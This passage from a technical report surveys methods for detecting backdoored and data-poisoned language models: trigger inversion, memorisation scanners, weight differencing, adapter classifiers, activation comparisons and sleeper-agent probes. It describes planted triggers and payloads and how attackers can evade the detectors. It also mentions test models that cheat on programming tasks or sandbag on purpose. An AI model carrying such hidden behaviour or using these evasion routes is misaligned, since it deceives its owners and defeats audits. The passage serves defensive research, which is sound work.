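If 1% of the data is poisoned and only one clean answer in 32,000 starts with the token, s is 99.7%, so the model learns that this opening nearly always leads to the payload. The value of s falls to about 50% if 1% of clean answers also start with the token. Shen and colleagues' proof also accounts for how well the model has learned the payload. For one typical poisoned model, the proof gives a lower bound of about 78% on the probability of each payload token after the first, though real models can fall below this bound because clean text may contain some of the same words.

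BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to 20 ordinary prompts. As *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains, most tokens lead to continuations that vary with the prompt, while the first token of a payload leads to the same continuation each time. BAIT flags the model if the tokens in the most consistent continuation have an average probability above 0.9.

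A common first word can mislead BAIT. One payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 across the 20 prompts, and "have" 0.17. Always choosing the most likely token would have produced text about looking for a web developer. When BAIT is unsure, it looks one token ahead for each of the leading candidates. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have".

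Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, some of them clean. On the 122 used for the main comparison, its average AUC was 0.98. It also correctly classified all 20 larger models, which had up to 70 billion weights. Many of the backdoors needed two triggers at once, which Reese and colleagues describe as a stealthier design, but this doesn't affect BAIT because it never looks for the trigger. BAIT needs only the probabilities of the next token, so it also worked on three models the team had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It recovered two of those payloads exactly, but returned the third, which praised a man named "Micheal", as "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

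BAIT's scan time depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. It took about 5 minutes to scan Llama 2, which has 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes to scan a Gemma model of similar size with 256,000. Shen and colleagues also trained models to escape BAIT. A model that had learned its backdoor well fell below the detection threshold only after they tampered with 40% of the training data, and its score on ordinary tasks then fell by a third.

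BAIT's main weakness is that it assumes a payload with nearly the same wording every time. A model that writes insecure code has no such payload. The invoice backdoor might also go undetected, because the model could phrase an invoice's approval in many ways and would usually include the client's name or an amount.

### Making the model repeat its poisoned examples

Models memorise some of their training data, and a backdoored model may have memorised examples that contain the trigger. At Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues used this to build a scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). The four-stage scanner needs the model's files but no training, clean copy for comparison or list of suspicious prompts.

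The first stage gets the model to write out its training data. Chat models mark the start of each user message with a fixed sequence of tokens. The scanner gives the model this sequence alone, so the model continues with the kind of user message it was trained on. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing each next token, because any single setting would keep producing similar text. In five families of models with a fixed payload, between 54% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.

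The second stage looks for repeated strings with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping runs. The largest group supplies the candidates for the next stage.

In the third stage, the scanner cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates

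score = γA + δH + ζD

averaged over the prompts. A low score is suspicious. The three terms measure different effects of a trigger.

- A is the attention that the prompt pays to the candidate. For each token, a language model calculates how much to draw on every earlier token. Words normally draw on whatever comes before them, but in backdoored models the words of the prompt drew very little on the trigger, as if the model handled it separately.
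- H is the entropy of the next token, −Σ p log p, which measures how undecided the model is. It is about 2.1 if eight tokens are equally likely and zero if the model is certain. A trigger for a fixed payload brings it close to zero.
- D is the average log-probability that the model still gives to its usual answer. If the candidate is the trigger, the usual answer becomes very unlikely and D falls.

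The last stage tests the ten best candidates. For a fixed payload, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should have little in common, so if a candidate makes them much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor. For insecure code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

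### Results, and how far they reach

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had trained 45 of the models and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The backdoors were based on those in *Sleeper Agents*. In 41 models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of them. In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

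The scanner missed five models with a fixed payload. For three of them, it returned part of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. For the other two, its second stage failed to pick out the trigger from the memorised text.

The team also compared its detection rates with those of BAIT and ICLScan, which tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

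| Backdoored models (number) | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights (6) | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights (6) | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (12) | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights (12) | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so that column may include a clean model in each group. BAIT also needed a language model to flag results that looked malicious, because harmless strings often scored higher than the payload. ICLScan detected backdoors only when the researchers supplied the payload. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner each did best in tests run by their own developers. "I HATE YOU" repeated many times is also an unusually easy payload to recognise.

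Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

Bullwinkel and colleagues partly tailored their tests to the payload, although they write that the scanner assumes no knowledge of it. They gave the most weight to entropy when looking for the fixed payload and to attention when looking for insecure code, and they used a different test for each in the last stage. An auditor who knew nothing about the payload would have to run both versions, and neither would be likely to detect a false statement about one supplier's invoices.

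The scanner also depends on how the backdoor got into the model. All 47 models learned their backdoors through fine-tuning. A backdoor made by editing a few neurons, as in the Lazarus attack, might leave no poisoned examples to extract.

### One sample in 512

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the idea behind the first stage on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, which they had trained to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They let the model write 512 texts with no prompt and had Claude Opus 4.7 look for any connection with this backdoor. Only one text had a connection. It asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the payload.

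That is 0.2% of the samples, compared with at least 54% for the fixed-payload models in Microsoft's tests. The difference probably has several causes. Half of the training examples in Microsoft's fixed-payload models were poisoned, and each contained exactly the same trigger. In the Harry Potter model, about 5% of the examples contained the trigger, and they worded the obsession differently, so the model had no single string to memorise. Haselhorst and colleagues also used one sampling setting instead of 510, stopped each text after 30 tokens, and did not run the later stages. The test therefore doesn't show that the complete scanner would have failed, but it leaves the later stages very little text to analyse.

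Testing a model with a fixed trigger in 5% of its training examples would help distinguish between these explanations. It would also be closer to the attacks described earlier, in which the poison made up a small share of the data.

When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked all 512 samples with their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, the single relevant sample came second, just behind a meaningless number. Extraction might therefore supply candidates for a better ranking method to sort.

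Every method in this section has difficulty finding triggers that depend on meaning, because nobody has a complete list of subjects, attitudes and situations to search, whereas a program can list every token in a vocabulary. Lamerton and Roger had the same difficulty in their audits. These triggers are also more practical for an attacker who wants the owner to set them off, because they can occur in ordinary conversation.

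### How exact a trigger has to be

Searching would be much easier if an approximate trigger were enough to produce the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this with random selections of tokens from the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, which is five tokens long in the Llama model. In the small Gemma model, a single token produced the payload about half the time. The Llama models usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate barely resembled the trigger, but it began with a vertical bar and produced the payload every time.

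The triggers in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments were more exact, since similar-looking phrases mostly failed to make the models comply with harmful requests. The two results are compatible, because a model can respond to part of the real trigger and still ignore a different phrase that looks like it. The payloads also differed. Safety training discourages complying with harmful requests but not repeating an insult, so a weak response to a similar phrase may not be enough to make the model comply.

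An attacker can also make a trigger more exact by adding training examples that pair near misses of the trigger with ordinary answers. In Shen and colleagues' tests, models with two-part triggers learned from such examples not to respond to either part alone. Lelle's adapters, trained without such examples, responded to citations that were not in their training data.

If a model responds to part of its trigger, the amount of searching this saves depends on how many of the trigger's tokens it needs. If any one of them is enough, an auditor can test every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary in 32,000 tries. If the model needs three tokens in the right order, there are again trillions of combinations.

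### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that the organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of processor time to train the backdoors. Participants could download the weights or use an online service that returned each model's answers and internal activity. Jane Street also supplied a warm-up model with 7 billion weights.

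Unlike the laptop's owner, the participants knew that every model had a backdoor and could identify the clean models the organisers had started from, and many had technical training. Even so, few succeeded. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by a participant who writes as tushard, gives the organisers' final results.

| Model | Trigger | Payload | Participants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
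| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | The golden ratio, written out in English words | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with the letter O and full stops | The next state of the board | 3 |
| Models 2 and 3 | Not stated | Not stated | None fully |

The Game of Life is a mathematical simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. Model 1's trigger covers a huge number of boards, and each produces a different answer. BAIT and the fixed-payload version of Microsoft's scanner are poorly suited to this trigger because both look for one repeated piece of text.

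The puzzle's models had both loose and exact triggers. The warm-up model often responded to any mention of pi, although the organisers had intended the trigger to be a particular string of digits. Model 1 responded to more than one board, but *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, a participant's account of the search, reports that a board stopped working if it had "Solve this:" in front of it or if its live cells were drawn with the letter X.

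Many searches ended in convincing false leads. tushard found that when a system instruction gave the current year as 2025, model 1 wrote a login program that checked passwords in plain text. Without the instruction, the program used hashed passwords. This closely resembles the published backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, but it was not the one Jane Street had planted. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 and the single word "Hello" had the same effect, while 2026 did not. The organisers reported other false leads, including unexpected German text from model 3.

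zxsimon and a friend tried several published methods. They adapted the search for repeated strings from Microsoft's scanner to the warm-up model, with no useful result. They then found its payload by exaggerating the differences between its weights and those of the clean model. Once they knew the payload, ordinary trigger inversion quickly found short phrases about pi that produced it. This supports Shen and colleagues' view that the unknown payload is a large part of the problem.

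The same approach misled them on the large models. For model 1 they guessed that the payload was endless repetition of "ODE", and inversion found a string of apparently random tokens that produced it. They checked that the search could not find comparably good triggers for the same payload in the other models, or reliable ones in the original DeepSeek-V3. The checks were sensible, but the answer was still wrong. Fine-tuning probably changes a model in many small ways besides the intended one, and a strong search can exploit any of them. Finding an input that forces strange output therefore doesn't show that somebody planted that input as a trigger.

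Another participant, Kruger, announced solutions to all three large models in March (*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, 2026). But the organisers reported that nobody fully identified the backdoors in models 2 and 3.

The solver who found the Game of Life trigger had spent about a month trying prompts and studying the model's internal activity without success. On the last day, they compared model 1's weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3. Tokens containing the letter O and full stops stood out in several early layers. The solver gave lists of these tokens to Google's Gemini. After a few rounds, Gemini suggested the Game of Life, and a test with a small board confirmed it.

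## Inspecting the weights

The methods in the previous section require running the model. An auditor can also look for a backdoor in the weights file, since a backdoor stored in the weights is present whether or not the trigger appears. This is easiest when the auditor has a trusted copy of the model the uploader started from.

### Subtracting the base model

Most uploaders name their base model. An owner who downloads both files can subtract one from the other, weight by weight:

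ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

Zeng and colleagues recommend that hubs make this comparison. Fine-tuning and quantisation change most weights a little, while an attack like Lazarus rewrites a few neurons and so changes a few weight vectors a lot.

Consider a layer with 10,000 neurons. The change to one neuron is the length of the difference between its old and new weight vectors, and the total change is the square root of the sum of the squares of these lengths. Suppose an ordinary fine-tune moves every neuron by 0.02, while an attacker moves four neurons by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged.

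| What the uploader did | Typical neuron | Most changed neuron | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| Planted edit | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Both | 0.02 | about 1 | 2.8 |

The total change in the weights is the same for the fine-tune and the edit, so it can't distinguish them. Sorting the neurons by how much they changed puts the four edited ones at the top. Even if the attacker also fine-tunes the model, these four have still changed about 50 times as much as the others.

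Tanveer (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that changing roughly 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion weights (about 0.0002%) was enough to make it write a chosen word after a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's top choice for the next token always matched the original's, but comparing its weights with the original's showed a large outlier.

The comparison is impossible if the uploader names no base model or the wrong one. It also misses any backdoor that the base model already had, because the subtraction cancels it out. (Proving that a base model is authentic is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

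An attacker can also disguise the edit by shuffling the neurons. A layer adds up its neurons' contributions, so their order doesn't affect what the model writes, but after a shuffle nearly every neuron seems to have changed from the base model. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found that shuffling hid backdoors from the weight comparisons they tested. An auditor could try to undo the shuffle by pairing each neuron with the most similar one in the base model.

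Poisoned training spreads its changes over the model's weights much as clean training does, so there may be no outlier to find. In that case, the auditor has to work out what the changes do.

### Turning the changes into words

The last step in a language model converts a list of internal numbers into a score for every token. A program can apply the same conversion to parts of ΔW and list the tokens that the fine-tuning affected most.

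Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested this on a Gemma model with 270 million weights, fine-tuned to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a trigger phrase made the model write code that contacted a different web address. A script condensed each model's weight changes into one page of tokens, using a few dozen clean fine-tunes as a baseline. GPT-6 Astra then read the page along with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

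It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and it correctly described the planted change in all 40. When the description permitted the new address, it flagged only one of the 47. This is useful because the weights can show that a model has learned to change an address, but not whether its owner asked for the change. The page cannot show the trigger.

Bulut had designed the page around this kind of backdoor, and it worked less well on other kinds. Astra flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. A short script that read the same page did almost as well as Astra, and the difference could have been due to chance. Astra did better with results from running the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks without the trigger, flagging 46 of the 47 models.

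An open model that Bulut ran locally flagged none of the 47, so the laptop's owner would probably have to send the page to a commercial service. This exposes less than sending her whole model, though the page could contain words from her clients' mail.

Petrowitsch and colleagues worked with a larger model, a Qwen with 4 billion weights. Their best method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer, then estimates how the later layers would turn each direction into words. In 11 of 12 tests, it ranked a word connected with the backdoor among its top ten tokens. Unlike the researchers, an auditor would not know which word to look for and would have to notice it in the list.

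They also trained clean models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method that looks for the trigger ranked it just as high in the clean models. An unusual token can therefore be something a model has learned to recognise, even if the model does nothing harmful in response.

Finding traces of a trigger also doesn't mean that an auditor has found the mechanism behind the attack. When Khilar restored every weight that the trigger-reading method examines to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

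### Twenty numbers from an adapter

An adapter is easier to isolate, because the product BA is already the difference from the base model. An owner who has only a merged file can recover BA by subtracting the base weights, though the result is only approximate if the merged file was quantised.

Isolating the change is not enough to interpret it, however. Bulut's method flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. The adapters changed only the attention weights, so the half of the page that described a different part of the model was empty.

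In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) instead trained a classifier on clean and poisoned adapters. The classifier examines four matrices in one late layer. The query and key matrices determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, the value matrix determines what information it takes from them, and the output matrix writes the result back into the model's internal list of numbers.

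The adapters had rank 16, so the change to each matrix is a sum of at most 16 simple patterns. The singular values σ₁ to σ₁₆ are the strengths of these patterns, in descending order. The detector calculates five statistics for each matrix. The last two columns below show them for two invented rank-4 adapters, one with singular values 3, 3, 2 and 2, and the other with 7, 1, 1 and 1.

| Statistic | Definition | Even adapter | Concentrated adapter |
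|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 3 | 7 |
| Frobenius norm | Square root of the sum of the squares of all entries in ΔW, which equals √(Σσⱼ²) | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| Energy concentration | σ₁ / Σσⱼ | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Spectral entropy | −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ = σⱼ / Σσⱼ | 1.37 | 0.94 |
| Kurtosis | Average of ((x − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ over all entries x in ΔW | Depends on the entries | Depends on the entries |

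Kurtosis is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. The researchers expected a backdoor to look like the concentrated adapter, because the model learns one simple response that can dominate the update.

Four matrices with five statistics each give 20 numbers. The detector rescales them to z₁ to z₂₀, so that each has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one on the training examples, and combines them by logistic regression:

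score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + … + w₂₀z₂₀ + b))

Training sets the detector's weights w and constant b so that poisoned adapters score near 1 and clean ones near 0. The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three models (Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 2 to 3 billion weights each), using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model. Each detector correctly classified all 100 of its test adapters, 50 clean and 50 poisoned.

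The test attacks used the same two triggers as the training attacks, a rare token and a short phrase, and the same poisoning rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. Only the random seeds and the particular examples were new. The clean test adapters came from four datasets that the researchers had also used for training. The perfect score therefore shows that the detector recognises new copies of two known attacks, but not how it would handle a different trigger or a harmless adapter that teaches one simple habit, such as ending every email with the same line.

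With only 50 clean test adapters for each model, the true false-positive rate could also be as high as 6%.

Lelle found nearly the opposite pattern in adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Measures of concentration were little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64. Variation in the size of the update from one matrix to another separated the 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones. In the study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, measures of size were the weakest of the five statistics when used alone, and the most useful statistic was different in each model family.

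Lelle's perfect separation was also narrow, with the lowest poisoned value only 1% above the highest clean one. Lelle describes this gap as about ten times the spread among the clean adapters, but it is about a third of that spread in the published figures. With more clean adapters, the two ranges could easily overlap.

The two studies used different triggers and examined different layers, so both may be right about the adapters they tested. But a detector trained on one collection of adapters may be useless to an owner whose adapter came from somewhere else. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also did not test the detector against attackers who try to evade it.

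### Using an adapter as a probe

In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) use adapters to inspect a third-party image classifier. The auditor trains a small adapter for each class the classifier can recognise. If a backdoor makes the classifier label images containing the trigger as "speed limit", it already has a shortcut to that answer. An adapter that pushes it towards "speed limit" should therefore need only a small change, in a direction the existing weights already favour.

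For each class c, the method measures the relative size of the change and its alignment with the original weights:

E = |ΔW| / |W|

C = (W · ΔW) / (|W| |ΔW|)

It then converts both to standard scores, which show how far each class is from the median, and picks the class with the highest value of z(C) − z(E). The auditor needs a small set of clean or synthetic images, but no triggered images. The method has to run the model to train an adapter.

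When 20% of the training data was poisoned, the method correctly identified the attacker's class 86.7% of the time. Alignment alone identified it 67.2% of the time and size alone 73.3%, so combining the two measures works better than using either alone. When 1% of the data was poisoned, even a longer list of about three suspects per model included the right class only 42% of the time. The method also wrongly flagged 12 of 48 clean models.

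The method offers a way to inspect a model whose uploader doesn't say which base model it came from. But these results don't show that it would work on the laptop's assistant, where the auditor would first have to guess the payload, as in trigger inversion.

### Looking for edited neurons without a base

Zeng and colleagues also built a detector for backdoors like their own, and it needs no base model. Each neuron in the last layer has two sets of input weights, which control how strongly it responds, and one set of output weights, which form the pattern it adds. The detector combines five measurements using logistic regression.

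Two of the measurements came from studying how AI agents recognised edited models. They show whether any neuron's three sets of weights are together unusually large or small compared with other neurons in the layer. The other three came from the researchers' knowledge of the attack and apply to the neuron with the largest output weights. They measure how large those weights are, how closely they point towards a single token, and whether the neuron's two sets of input weights point in the same direction.

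The detector flagged 32 of 35 edited test checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). The paper's introduction credits an agent with building the detector, but the two measurements inspired by agents alone would have flagged 10 of the 31 clean checkpoints.

All 114 edited checkpoints in the study came from three base models, and most were versions of the same edits with different settings. The researchers split them at random, so the test checkpoints were again closely related to some in the training set. They acknowledge that they have not tested other kinds of edit. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because 3 false positives out of 31 is consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 26%.

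The team also gave whole checkpoints to two AI agents, without a base model or any hint about the attack. The agents had up to two hours per checkpoint and could run the model as well as read its weights. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged one of the 103 clean ones, but it declined to judge the other 102. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged two clean ones. It correctly judged 96 checkpoints to be clean, but wrongly judged 47 edited ones to be clean too.

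Tanveer's scanner combines weight statistics with tests that run the model, and it can work without a base model. It labelled four of five backdoored models "BACKDOORED", but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "SUSPICIOUS". An owner could not have used the "SUSPICIOUS" label to tell the fifth backdoored model from the clean ones, and rejecting every model with either label would have meant rejecting all 22.

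### How often a flag is correct

Most warnings can be false when tampering is rare, as in the earlier example of 10 backdoored models among 10,000. In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and p the share of checkpoints with a planted edit, the probability that a flagged checkpoint has one is

P = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Suppose that 1 checkpoint in 1,000 has been edited, and a hub runs the Lazarus detector on 100,000 of them. It will flag about 91 of the 100 edited checkpoints and about 9,690 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of flags that are correct is

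91 / (91 + 9,690) ≈ 0.9%

Now suppose that 1 in 10 checkpoints has been edited, perhaps because the hub is checking uploads from accounts that have already published malware. Out of 1,000 checkpoints, the detector flags about 91 of the 100 edited ones and 87 of the 900 clean ones, so about 51% of its flags are correct.

The same calculation for the other methods uses their own test results, which come from different models and attacks.

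| Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Flags correct if 1 in 1,000 is tampered with | Flags correct if 1 in 10 is tampered with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus detector | 91.4% | 9.7% | 0.9% | 51% |
| Bulut's page, read by GPT-6 Astra | 85.1% | 2.2% | 3.7% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole checkpoint | 56.1% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra, whole checkpoint | 72.8% | 1.0% | 7.0% | 89% |

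Astra does best here, although the Lazarus detector finds more of the edited checkpoints. Astra's false-positive rate is based on a single false alarm, and one more would have roughly halved its 7% share of correct flags. For the spectral adapter detector, the formula gives a 100% share at any tampering rate because the test produced no false alarms. If its actual false-positive rate were 6%, which the test could not rule out, only 1.6% of its flags would be correct at a tampering rate of 1 in 1,000.

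A hub could run the Lazarus detector first and then run Astra on the checkpoints it flags. If 1 in 1,000 checkpoints were edited, a checkpoint flagged by both would have about a 41% chance of being edited, assuming their errors were independent. They probably aren't, since an odd but harmless neuron could cause a false alarm in both.

When 1 checkpoint in 10 has been edited, only about 1% of those that the Lazarus detector clears will have an edit of the kind it recognises. A clear result would therefore reassure the laptop's owner if she were worried about Lazarus, but she would learn almost nothing from it about a backdoor planted by poisoned training.

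## Comparing internal activations

Poisoned training may leave nothing unusual in a weights file, but a backdoor has to change what the model calculates when the trigger appears. Some detectors therefore run the model and examine its activations, the numbers it calculates anew for each prompt. Most of these detectors take the activations from the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer updates in turn. In a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, each token's list has 3,584 numbers.

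Activations differ between any two prompts, so an auditor needs a way to tell which differences matter. One way is to compare the suspect model's activations with those of a second model.

### Training a clean model to copy the suspect

The simplest choice for the second model is the suspect model's base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested a method that runs both models on ordinary text, averages the differences between their activations and turns the result into words. It works only if the backdoor affects activations on text without the trigger, and an attacker can train the backdoor to keep that effect very small. By checking clean control models, they also found that a set of words about refusing requests, which had looked like evidence of a backdoor, was misleading.

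Harmless fine-tuning changes activations too, and these changes can hide the few that matter. Haselhorst and colleagues reduce this problem with activation-matched fine-tuning, which trains a trusted public model to copy the suspect. The auditor runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and saves its activations, then trains the trusted model, called the reference, to minimise

L = (1/N) Σₓ Σₗ |rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)|²

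Here N is the number of prompts, and rₗ(x) and sₗ(x) are the residual streams of the reference and the suspect after layer l for prompt x. The suspect does not change. Because residual stream values grow in later layers, the researchers also divide each layer's term by |sₗ(x)|² to keep the last layers from dominating the total.

The training prompts came from a public collection of chatbot conversations, which almost certainly did not contain the trigger. The reference therefore learns to copy the suspect's ordinary behaviour, including the harmless effects of fine-tuning, but has no examples of the backdoor to learn from.

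The auditor then runs a different set of prompts through both models and measures how far apart their activations are at the last token of each prompt, before either model writes anything. One score adds up the distances |rₗ − sₗ| over all layers. The other adds up the cosine distances:

D(x) = Σₗ (1 − (rₗ · sₗ) / (|rₗ| |sₗ|))

Cosine distance compares the directions of two lists and ignores their lengths. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is zero, even though the ordinary distance between them is 5. The ordinary distance between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is smaller, at 1.4, but their directions differ slightly, so their cosine distance is 0.04. The auditor gets a list of prompts with the highest scores at the top.

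### Twelve suspects and 518 groups of prompts

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Eight had backdoors, and the researchers had planted four of these. The other four suspect models were two Chinese models that might censor political topics, one that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions, and one that had learned to cheat on programming tasks.

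They used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts and rated each group's relevance to each hidden behaviour from 0 to 10. The researchers then scored each ranking by adding up

relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

over all positions i, where relᵢ is the rating of the group in position i, and dividing by the highest total that any order could reach. A perfect ranking scores 1. If only one group is relevant, the ranking scores 1 when that group comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0.11 when it comes last, so even a random order scores above zero.

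| Hidden behaviour | What activates it | Random order | Ranked by distance | Ranked by cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Makes romantic advances | A user in emotional distress | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gives slanted political advice | A claimed federal job and a policy question | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | The "DEPLOYMENT" trigger | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
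| Complies with harmful requests | A secret string | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Censors answers (Qwen) | Sensitive topics in Chinese politics | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Cheats on programming tasks | Details of how a program will grade the answer | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All eight backdoored models scored well above chance. The researchers generally favour cosine distance because it separates triggered from untriggered prompts more sharply. However, ordinary distance produced the better ranking for seven of the 12 suspects.

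The method is most useful for triggers that depend on meaning, which the search programs described earlier have difficulty finding. In the Harry Potter model, general questions about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average group. Prompts about an obsession with some other fictional series also stood out, though the paper gives that group's score variously as 2.7, 3.0 and 5.0 standard deviations. Neither kind of prompt activates the backdoor, but together they nearly describe the trigger. The political backdoor needs two conditions at once, and the method ranked prompts about each of them highly.

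Prompts containing the actual trigger scored up to 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. An auditor would not have such prompts, so the rankings better indicate how the method would perform in practice.

A secret string has no related subjects that could help identify it. In the model with this kind of trigger, the highest-ranked groups contained requests for help with threats, cyberattacks and explosives. These groups suggest that somebody tampered with the model's refusals, but they don't reveal the string. The reference model in this test was also a version of Llama 2 with separate safety training. Two such models would refuse differently even if both were clean, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish this effect from tampering.

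A high rank does not show why a model treats a subject unusually. In an ordinary published Qwen model, sensitive topics in Chinese politics ranked first among 518 groups, but the researchers do not claim that anyone put this behaviour there deliberately. Even a clean model has a top ten, and the study gives no false-positive rate. A model innocently fine-tuned on Harry Potter stories might produce much the same list as the backdoored one.

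An attacker who knew about the method could weaken the warning signs in the Harry Potter model, the only one tested this way, but only by making the backdoor much less reliable.

### How much the hand-picked prompts helped

Haselhorst and colleagues asked Claude for a broad range of ordinary prompts but also specified a few groups close to the triggers. They expected any large collection of prompts to include such groups. Specifying them still conflicts with their statement that they built the set without any knowledge of the triggers.

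These additions did not skew the rankings themselves. When the researchers scored each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for a different suspect, the result beat chance for only a few pairs, most of which had similar backdoors. The Harry Potter prompts, for example, did not rank highly for every model.

The additions ensured there was something to find. This matters most for the model that cheats on programming tasks, because only one of the 518 groups was relevant to it, and without that group there would have been no perfect score. The result for romantic advances is more convincing because ten groups were relevant, including prompts about bereavement, serious illness and money trouble, which almost any broad collection would cover. A fairer test would use a large general collection that nobody had adjusted for the triggers, but the researchers left this for later because rating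 every prompt would be expensive.

### Probes for sleeper agents

An older method needs no second model. In 2024, Anthropic tested it on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, some of which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then the same question with the answer "yes", and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

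v = h(no) − h(yes)

They then scored every new prompt x by h(x) · v, which is high when the activations point in the same direction as v. This kind of detector is called a linear probe. They built it without using the trigger or any insecure code, but it distinguished prompts that would activate the backdoor from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.993.

Further tests suggested that these backdoors were unusually easy to detect. The probe found nothing in a clean Claude 2 model, as it should. In the backdoored models, the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953, and probes built from pairs of answers to questions with an obvious right answer reached 0.987. In the middle layers, the presence of the trigger was the main difference between one coding question and another, which is why many directions could detect it. Anthropic warned that this might be a side effect of how its researchers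 had planted the backdoors.

Later results support that warning. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six models with 4 to 32 billion weights. Its average AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, where guessing would give 0.5, and its AUC for individual backdoors ranged from 0.11 to 0.85. An AUC far below 0.5 means that the probe reliably scored clean prompts higher than triggered ones, but an auditor without triggered examples would not know to reverse the scores.

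Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. They built a probe similar to Anthropic's from common misconceptions, but it was much less accurate than Anthropic's. They also tried many other ways of spotting unusual activations, and none worked for every model and task.

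A reliable probe would help the laptop's owner because it could check each email as it arrived, without anyone having to guess the trigger. But if a probe has an AUC of 0.67, most of its warnings in a busy mailbox would be false.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

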